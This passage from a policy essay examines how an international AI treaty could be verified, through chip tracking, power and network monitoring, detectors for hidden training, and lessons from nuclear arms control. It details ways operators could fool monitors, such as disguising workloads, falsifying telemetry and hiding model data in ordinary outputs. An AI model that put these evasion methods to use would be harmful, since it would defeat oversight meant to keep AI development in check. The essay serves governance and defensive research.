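However, a violator can pass a compute limit without gaining a dangerous capability. Training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would keep those 10,000 chips busy for four years. The same chips would pass the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft within days, when the violator may still be far from matching the best existing models. A limit that low therefore works as an early warning. How far the violator still has to go depends on its algorithms, since an efficient developer may need only a small fraction of Grok 4's compute.

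If a government expelled the inspectors from a very large declared site, the other side would know at once but have almost no time to act. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could reach 10^26 FLOP in two days, assuming the government could use all the chips efficiently on one run. An agreement that leaves such sites intact therefore has to make them physically hard to misuse as well as easy to monitor.

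### Finding the chips

The simplest way to track chips is to start at the factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They also think no country could now build a factory for frontier chips in secret. China would still have to open its own chip factories to foreign inspectors.

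The chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million missing. Even a gap of 1% of the total would matter. If each missing chip were about as powerful as an H100, together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks.

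Timing signals can also help to show where a registered chip is. Servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to answer from elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for American export controls, but suggest that they could also help monitor an international agreement.

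Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square metres, and a small building with rows of cooling towers stands out. The researcher Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres, and it found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as many hotels and supermarkets, so sharper images would not help much.

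Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre uses nearly as much power at night as during the day, which distinguishes it from most commercial buildings but not from cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, and an owner with private generators may not appear in its records. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though they are less confident about the larger figure.

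If tracking new chips works, though, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of the agreement. After that, a secret stock could not easily grow, and its owner would have trouble replacing failed chips.

### Inspections and limits on links

Once a site is on the register, inspectors can visit it, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. They also point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready yet. For example, inspectors who can't tell what a machine is doing can at least confirm that it is off. But a rack of chips looks the same on camera whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

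One answer is to restrict the connections between chips so that a large training run becomes impractical. During training, thousands of chips constantly share their adjustments to the model. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of adjustments is about two terabytes. Answering users in text needs far less traffic. If 128 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, together they send out about one megabyte a second.

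Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate freely with one another, but cap their connection to everything else at, say, ten megabytes a second. That is plenty for text, but sending one full set of adjustments to another group would take more than two days. Scher and Thiergart believe engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. A government that threw the inspectors out would have to rewire the site, which would add to its breakout time.

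Caps on links become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. If they cut the traffic a thousandfold, sharing the adjustments would take about three minutes instead of two days. Even without links to other chips, 128 H100s could train a model with 10^24 FLOP in seven or eight months, though reaching 10^26 would take about sixty years. Caps on links are therefore much better suited to enforcing a high limit on training compute than a low one.

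### Telling training from other work

During training, chips repeatedly calculate, pause to exchange results, and adjust the model's weights. In a large run, this cycle often repeats about once a second, and the chips' power use rises and falls with it. Chips that serve users don't show such a regular pattern, and several teams have tried to use this difference to detect hidden training.

Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari then went through five rounds of devising disguises and improving the detector. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest kinds of disguised work that were new to the detector. A government that owns the chips could also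 falsify the readings, unless special hardware protects them.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Five seconds of recording was enough to distinguish training, ordinary AI use and other computing with 97% accuracy. They also tested four disguises, each time using a detector trained on the other three but not on that one. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, which mixed a light form of training with permitted work. Adding a rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so even successful hiding would lengthen the breakout time.

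A detector trained on known disguises may miss new ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the declared work on one H200 chip and set a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in nearly nine hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. The method also depends on an honest recording. If the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

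Putting one meter on the whole building's power supply would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

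In small experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model, which would turn a three-day training run on 10,000 H100s into one of six to eleven days. But all the power data were simulated. In a real data centre, batteries might smooth out the signal, and other machines with a regular cycle could trigger false alarms.

Power meters are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the type of numbers and where the chip stores them, and the operator controls both. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found from measurements on the older A100 chip that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. That is about as much as the training run in the 10,000-chip example, which uses 40%.

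When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the most an operator could hide fell to about 6% in the best case. At 6%, the 10,000 chips would need about 20 days instead of three to reach 10^24 FLOP, and more than five years to reach 10^26. A meter is therefore useful for detecting hidden work but poor at measuring how much there is, at least until someone also checks the declared work.

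### Checking the work itself

To learn which model a chip is running, inspectors need evidence from the computation. Many chips already have security features that could provide some of this evidence. Secure boot lets only approved software start, and Confidential Computing shields data while the chip processes it. With improvements, a chip could keep a protected log of its work that inspectors could check without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But both countries would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a log from an American chip. Older chips might also need replacing.

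A separate secure processor beside each chip would avoid some of this. The best-known design, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), would compare the chip's memory with the declared work and could control which other chips the chip connects to. A sealed case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the wider FlexHEG project as being at an early design stage, and the two years have since passed.

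Monitoring the data that enter and leave a site needs no changes to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that calculates a short code, called a hash, from all of these data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but if the owner later substituted other data, the hashes wouldn't match. Inspectors would keep the hashes, pick some at random and demand the data behind them. If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Each country would rely on its own processors and use optical splitters to watch the other's, so neither would have to trust the other's equipment.

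The design was untested when Cankaya and colleagues published it in June. It has a serious gap, because an operator could hide information in small variations in a model's ordinary answers. The researchers calculate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Taps inside the data centre would give inspectors a closer view. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists the engineering questions that remain, including whether split optical signals stay strong enough and whether factories could make enough of the devices.

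Closing the gap depends on re-running declared work exactly. An inspector gives a recorded question to the declared model on another machine and compares the new answer with the recorded one. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so honest answers can differ a little, and a cheating operator can blame rounding for other differences. The method in *DiFR* (2025) tests whether the differences are larger than rounding can explain. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip, as long as the inspector knows details such as the software and settings. If this also works for large commercial systems, operators will be able to hide far less in the answers.

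The re-running has to happen somewhere that protects the model from theft. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes isolated facilities that would test random samples of the recorded work. This could show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would therefore add up the computing that the declared work required and use meters or taps to check how much capacity was left over.

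Engineers have begun to try these methods together. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs another pilot on racks of H100s in a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute's team plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan beforehand, and publishes its results even when a method fails. This matters because the people who built the detectors also devised most of the disguises in the published tests.

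### What people can reveal

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can uncover a secret data centre, which equipment at declared sites cannot do. Scher, the lead drafter of MIRI's treaty, lists them among 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), along with search warrants, undercover operations and auditors who work inside companies. One model is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers asylum, which could be extended to their families.

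The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Governments that hide projects choose loyal staff and can threaten their relatives, so the true chance per person may be much lower. Interviewers can look for contradictions between staff members' accounts, but lie detectors are too unreliable to settle a case.

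AI is also weakening this layer of verification. A secret project once needed many engineers, any of whom might have second thoughts and report it. As models take over research, a government could run the project with fewer people. Scher warns that a secret project will eventually need only chips and capable models, and considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for any agreement that restricts research.

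### Cases that slip past the monitors

A developer could spread one training run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 100 H100s each have as many chips as one site with 10,000, but none of them would stand out on a satellite image or an electricity bill. This is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings, and why they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. But a run spread over many sites would be less efficient, and more landlords, technicians and suppliers might notice something.

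Better algorithms make hidden sites harder to find because the same job needs fewer chips. If that need falls threefold each year, as MIRI's drafters assume, a job that takes 10,000 H100s today will take about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can usually find a site of the larger size but usually miss one of the smaller size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail, well before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones.

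The research restrictions in MIRI's draft are meant to slow such progress, but much of this research is hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had developed about half of the methods using fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world.

Inspectors would have a better chance later, when the developer wanted to try the idea on a large scale. They could review the code for every big training run on monitored chips and stop any that used an unfamiliar method. Scher guesses informally that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but there is little evidence for that figure.

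Models also use more and more compute after training, to reason at length or to work as agents. A limit on training would not stop a country from running a million copies of an existing model on AI research. Training and use are also becoming harder to tell apart, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems, which looks much like ordinary use from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

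Inspectors would then have to know which models the chips run and what people ask those models to do. AI companies already use software to screen requests for dangerous content. Scher thinks extending this screening to AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every chip would be very hard.

Military sites are harder still, since neither army is likely to let the other's inspectors into its computing centres. The two countries could count the chips that go in and meter the power from outside, although the armed forces might consider even this too revealing. (Arms control has always had to trade openness against security.)

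They could instead exempt a fixed number of chips. With 1,000 exempt H100s, an army would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only a month to reach 10^24. This exemption would do little harm to an agreement with a high limit, but it would undermine one with a limit as low as MIRI's. The army could also use the exempt chips to run existing models however it liked.

### Time and money

The estimates of when each method could be ready mostly assume that governments want it and pay for it.

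| Method | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Inspections, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Almost immediately |
| Demonstration of a device that records a data centre's traffic | A few months for a small team (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Checks on the location, users and use of exported chips | About a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Secure processors beside existing chips | Up to two years to design and test, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) |
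| Verification of rules for AI in data centres generally | A few years of serious effort (Oxford Martin School) |

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would first need large investments. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers of verification until much more research is done. The 2026 test results are encouraging, but two of the detectors were tested on a single chip and the building-wide meter on simulated data, and none of the tests involved a government with years to prepare.

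Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration device to cost less than the engineers who build it. Equipping all of the world's 20.2 million AI chips would cost far more. At roughly $31,000 each, the chips are worth about $630 billion, so monitoring equipment that added 1% to their cost would come to around $6 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten inspectors at each, at $200,000 a year per person, would cost between $0.7 billion and $2.7 billion annually. These are rough illustrations, but even several times as much would be small compared with what companies spend on the chips.

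Governments could sign an agreement before every verification method is ready. With registers, inspectors and cameras, they could start with a limit around 10^26 FLOP, restrict the links inside the largest sites and switch off machines whose work they couldn't identify. They would then detect a large project at a known site and probably one at a big secret site. A limit near 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to verify, because a thousand hidden chips could exceed it within a month, and there is currently no dependable way to find them.

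## What nuclear and other arms control shows

Governments have signed many arms control treaties even though they have never been able to verify one perfectly. Some of these treaties lasted for decades, but governments secretly violated others on a large scale. For four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and that period is a test of how much a technology lead is worth.

### The American nuclear monopoly

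The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. That lead was at least five times as long as the American lead in AI appears to be today. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that experts and officials often look to this period for clues about superintelligence.

In principle, the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb project. But it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948. American planners did not know where most of the Soviet nuclear sites were, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. A few Americans argued for a preventive war, but most officials thought it wrong as well as impractical. They also believed they had more time than they did. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought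 mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

The United States tried to keep its nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, much as the United States now restricts chip exports. But the Soviet Union found ore at home and in Eastern Europe. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Hiroshima had also shown everyone that a bomb could work.

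An AI lead would have to differ from the US nuclear lead in several ways to achieve more. Better AI may speed up AI research enough that the leader advances faster than rivals can copy it, whereas having a bomb did not help anyone design the next one. The leader would also need a way to stop its rival without starting a war, perhaps by hacking, and it would have to know where the rival's project was and be willing to act. But an AI lead may be easier to lose. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what its spies had learned, while a government that steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them.

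The United States still had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union after its monopoly ended. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how it first tried to lock in its advantage with a larger stockpile, until much of the gap disappeared in the early 1960s. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when neither side could expect to win the arms race. This fits the idea that a leading country has little reason to sign an agreement while it thinks its lead will last.

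### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. A State Department committee concluded in early 1946 that inspections alone would not work, because the same plants could make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and license safer work. Any country that then built such a plant itself would be in violation, whatever the plant was for. MIRI's draft treaty uses the same idea when it presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

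The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs before setting up controls. It also wanted to keep its veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check anything. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

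Exchanging concessions in smaller steps would have been fairer, but perhaps no offer would have succeeded, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Amodei's plan for AI has a similar timing problem, since the United States would widen its lead before offering China a broad agreement.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) uses this dispute as a warning for AI in *Proving the Negative*. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. Each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept politically, not by calculating what seismometers could miss. Inspections could also be used for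 spying.

The dispute had a real technical basis, because a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. The evidence did not settle how much risk was acceptable. Daley expects the same argument over the size of secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect.

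The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two countries then conducted more than a thousand underground tests. An AI agreement that limited only large training runs could likewise push developers towards work that is harder to see, such as using existing models to do research.

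### Unequal bargains

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to promise never to acquire any and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, including three that never joined the treaty and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

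Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why so many governments accepted inspections. The superpowers pressed them to join, and some got concessions in exchange. Inspecting a nuclear plant also reveals little about a country's other forces. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections could convince Moscow it was not building a bomb.

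The United States and China could use this model to restrain everyone else, but we can learn little from it about how they could restrain each other. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japan accepted partly because it would probably have fallen further behind in a race. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. So a country that is behind can accept second place if a race looks worse and it gets something for its security. But that acceptance may not last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

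### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, within the breakout time, which is how long a government would need to turn that material into a weapon. Until the 1990s, however, its inspectors mainly checked the sites and material that governments had declared. Iraq passed these inspections while secretly working to enrich uranium, partly at a research centre that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

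In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to more places, and the right to take samples that may reveal traces of secret work. The protocol is voluntary, and most countries have accepted it. An AI agreement would face the same problem of secret work, in undeclared data centres. But once the chips are removed, a training run leaves nothing comparable to the particles that inspectors can find years after uranium has been enriched.

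### Missiles, and the end of New START

The first agreements on long-range missiles needed no inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of 1972, satellites could count missile silos. Vaynman and Volpe add that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. The two had once used similar launch pads, but by then the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger.

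The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The solution was to give inspectors permanent access to a single missile factory (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Fujimoto and Benz describe a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

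The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The START treaties covered long-range nuclear weapons. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 warheads and inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready. The technical methods still worked, but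 the two governments no longer wanted to use them together.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Because so many people kept the secret for so long, whistleblowers in a police state are probably much less likely to expose a programme than the size of its staff would suggest.

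Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley cites disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspection agency with 193 member states, according to *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026). Its inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and they also visit ordinary chemical plants. Chemical companies accepted these visits partly because governments limited what inspectors could see. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but used sarin in 2017, according to the agency's investigators. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site, but none has ever done so.

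The difference in results is due partly to the inspectors and partly to the weapons themselves. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, but it can grow a biological one from a small sample. AI resembles both in part, because a large training run needs a large building, but the finished model is easy to copy.

### Why inspections can expose as well as reassure

Coe and Vaynman argue that countries rarely agree to limit their arms, even when both would save money by doing so, because inspections meant to catch cheating can also reveal things like where a base is weak or how to attack it. Without that risk, a country could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere. A workable agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack.

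Their model includes a condition for when a country will keep its word. Leaving out a small discount for delay, it is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheat loses if the agreement ends, G is what it gains from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 7. If spying alone gives a 30% chance of detection, the left side is only 4.4, so cheating pays. Inspections would have to raise the chance to at least 62.5%.

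But the inspecting country could also use what it learns from inspections to attack. If the inspections needed to reach 62.5% would make an attack worth more to it than the agreement, no level of inspection can satisfy both sides.

Iraq shows why a government may resist inspections even when it has no banned weapons to hide. In the 1990s it blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the security office that protected him, although it had given up its weapons programmes. The CIA had agents in the inspection teams and was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, so inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have made a coup easier. The United States took Iraq's resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the resulting doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

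The naval treaties avoided this problem because battleships took years to build and spies could see the work. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly because inspections would have shown how weak those forces were. China might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres. If inspectors found far fewer good chips than the United States had feared, it might conclude that it could safely race ahead.

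### Where AI computing falls

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain which weapons governments manage to limit. These are how easily others can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied these variables to 24 technologies.

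| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Highly integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | Several treaties |
| Warships and aircraft | Yes | Yes | Treaties checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical weapons | No | In industry, but not in armed forces | Treaty with inspections that protect companies |
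| Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | No | Yes | Almost no agreements, and none with proper verification |

They call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to end up there, because military AI will look much like civilian AI and inspecting it could reveal secrets about many other systems. They left microprocessors out of their data because a chip is only a component of a weapon.

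Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology because they are hard to hide, but one site may serve companies, spies and soldiers. Whether inspectors need to tell military from civilian work depends on what the agreement limits. They don't need to if it caps every large training run. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1930s could have limited tanks by banning all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify but very costly for the civilian economy. A low cap on all AI training would also be easier to verify and costly for the civilian economy.

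A cap does not solve the second problem, because inspectors would still be entering buildings full of commercial and military secrets. Both variables are also changing in ways that make verification harder, as armed forces and companies use AI more widely and training increasingly looks like ordinary use. Satellites went through a similar change. They had few uses when governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967. By the late 1970s they did many jobs, any spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it, and talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. If AI follows the same path, an agreement will be harder to verify in five years than it would be now.

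Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what countries do with such technologies instead of what they build. The understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions is one such limit. But other countries can respond to a violation only after it happens, which is of little use if the danger is losing control of the system.

### An agreement on warning

Daley's article, published by War on the Rocks in August 2026, considers an agreement less restrictive than a cap. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and ban undeclared ones, but both could keep building more capable models. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare these with lists of chips and request access if it found a discrepancy.

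This would give earlier warning than the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. It also has a precedent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and when Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving this notice.

Daley thinks the bargain makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leader expected to pull away, by keeping to the bargain it would be telling its rival when to act, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's project. But if both expect to stay close, each benefits from fewer surprises.

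His main concern is that better monitoring can expose more secrets. Even a bare record of how much computing a site does could show when a company starts a large run, how often its chips fail and when its next model is likely to appear. Better AI would make violations easier to find in such records, but it would also make secrets easier to find, including in old records the other side had kept. The inspected country might therefore share less, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents at home could use that doubt to demand still more access.

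The INF negotiations show that governments can sometimes escape this cycle by asking for less. Daley similarly wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and let that country check what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have tested ways to do this on six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work for a whole agreement against a determined government. Monitoring also has to detect violations during training, because a country that learns of one afterwards may be too late to stop the other side from copying the model.

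### Where the comparison fails

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field, so the comparison is clearly popular. It has at least five weaknesses:

- **Commercial value.** Nuclear technology has few civilian uses besides electricity and medicine. AI has uses in almost every industry, so limits would cost far more.
- **Copying.** Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the owner's accounts. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.
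- **Speed.** The first START treaty took nine years to negotiate. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a limit proposed at the start of such talks would be about 20,000 times too loose at the end.
- **Private developers.** Governments built the bomb, but companies build frontier AI. The chemical weapons agency can't make an AI company submit its tests for review, as Sofi points out.
- **No accepted parity.** The main missile treaties came after both superpowers had accepted that neither could win. Washington and Beijing have accepted nothing of the kind.

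*Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay by Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, says that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. It also warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes nuclear arms control look more successful than it has been.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that governments can count missiles but not general-purpose software, and that China would cheat while American companies obeyed the law. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also point to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that spread nuclear knowledge for civilian use, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

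States have cheated on arms control treaties, and the Soviet biological programme is probably the strongest example. But this record is a better argument against treaties without inspections than against all treaties. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including those already in circulation. If officials can track chips well enough to do that, they can probably also count many of them for an agreement.

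### What people still take from it

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), defends a narrower use of nuclear experience. It distinguishes IAEA inspections, which check that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, from arms control, in which rivals check each other's weapons. AI would probably need both, since each government would have to supervise its own companies and then convince the other government that it had done so. Panda and McKeon also stress that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology has. Better chip monitoring alone is therefore unlikely to produce an agreement.

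Fujimoto and Benz still recommend the nuclear example because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on things they could verify. They think it may be too early for limits on military AI and suggest starting with measures that make each side's work more open without restricting it.

Scientists can also prepare before politicians are ready. An international group of experts spent two decades developing methods to detect nuclear tests, and these methods later became part of the 1996 treaty banning all such tests. That treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. AI is changing too quickly for a twenty-year effort, so Daley wants short rounds of joint testing that begin before governments settle their positions.

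A shorter precedent comes from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974 but had never ratified it, largely because they disagreed about verification. In 1990 they agreed on new inspection rules, and the treaty took effect that December.
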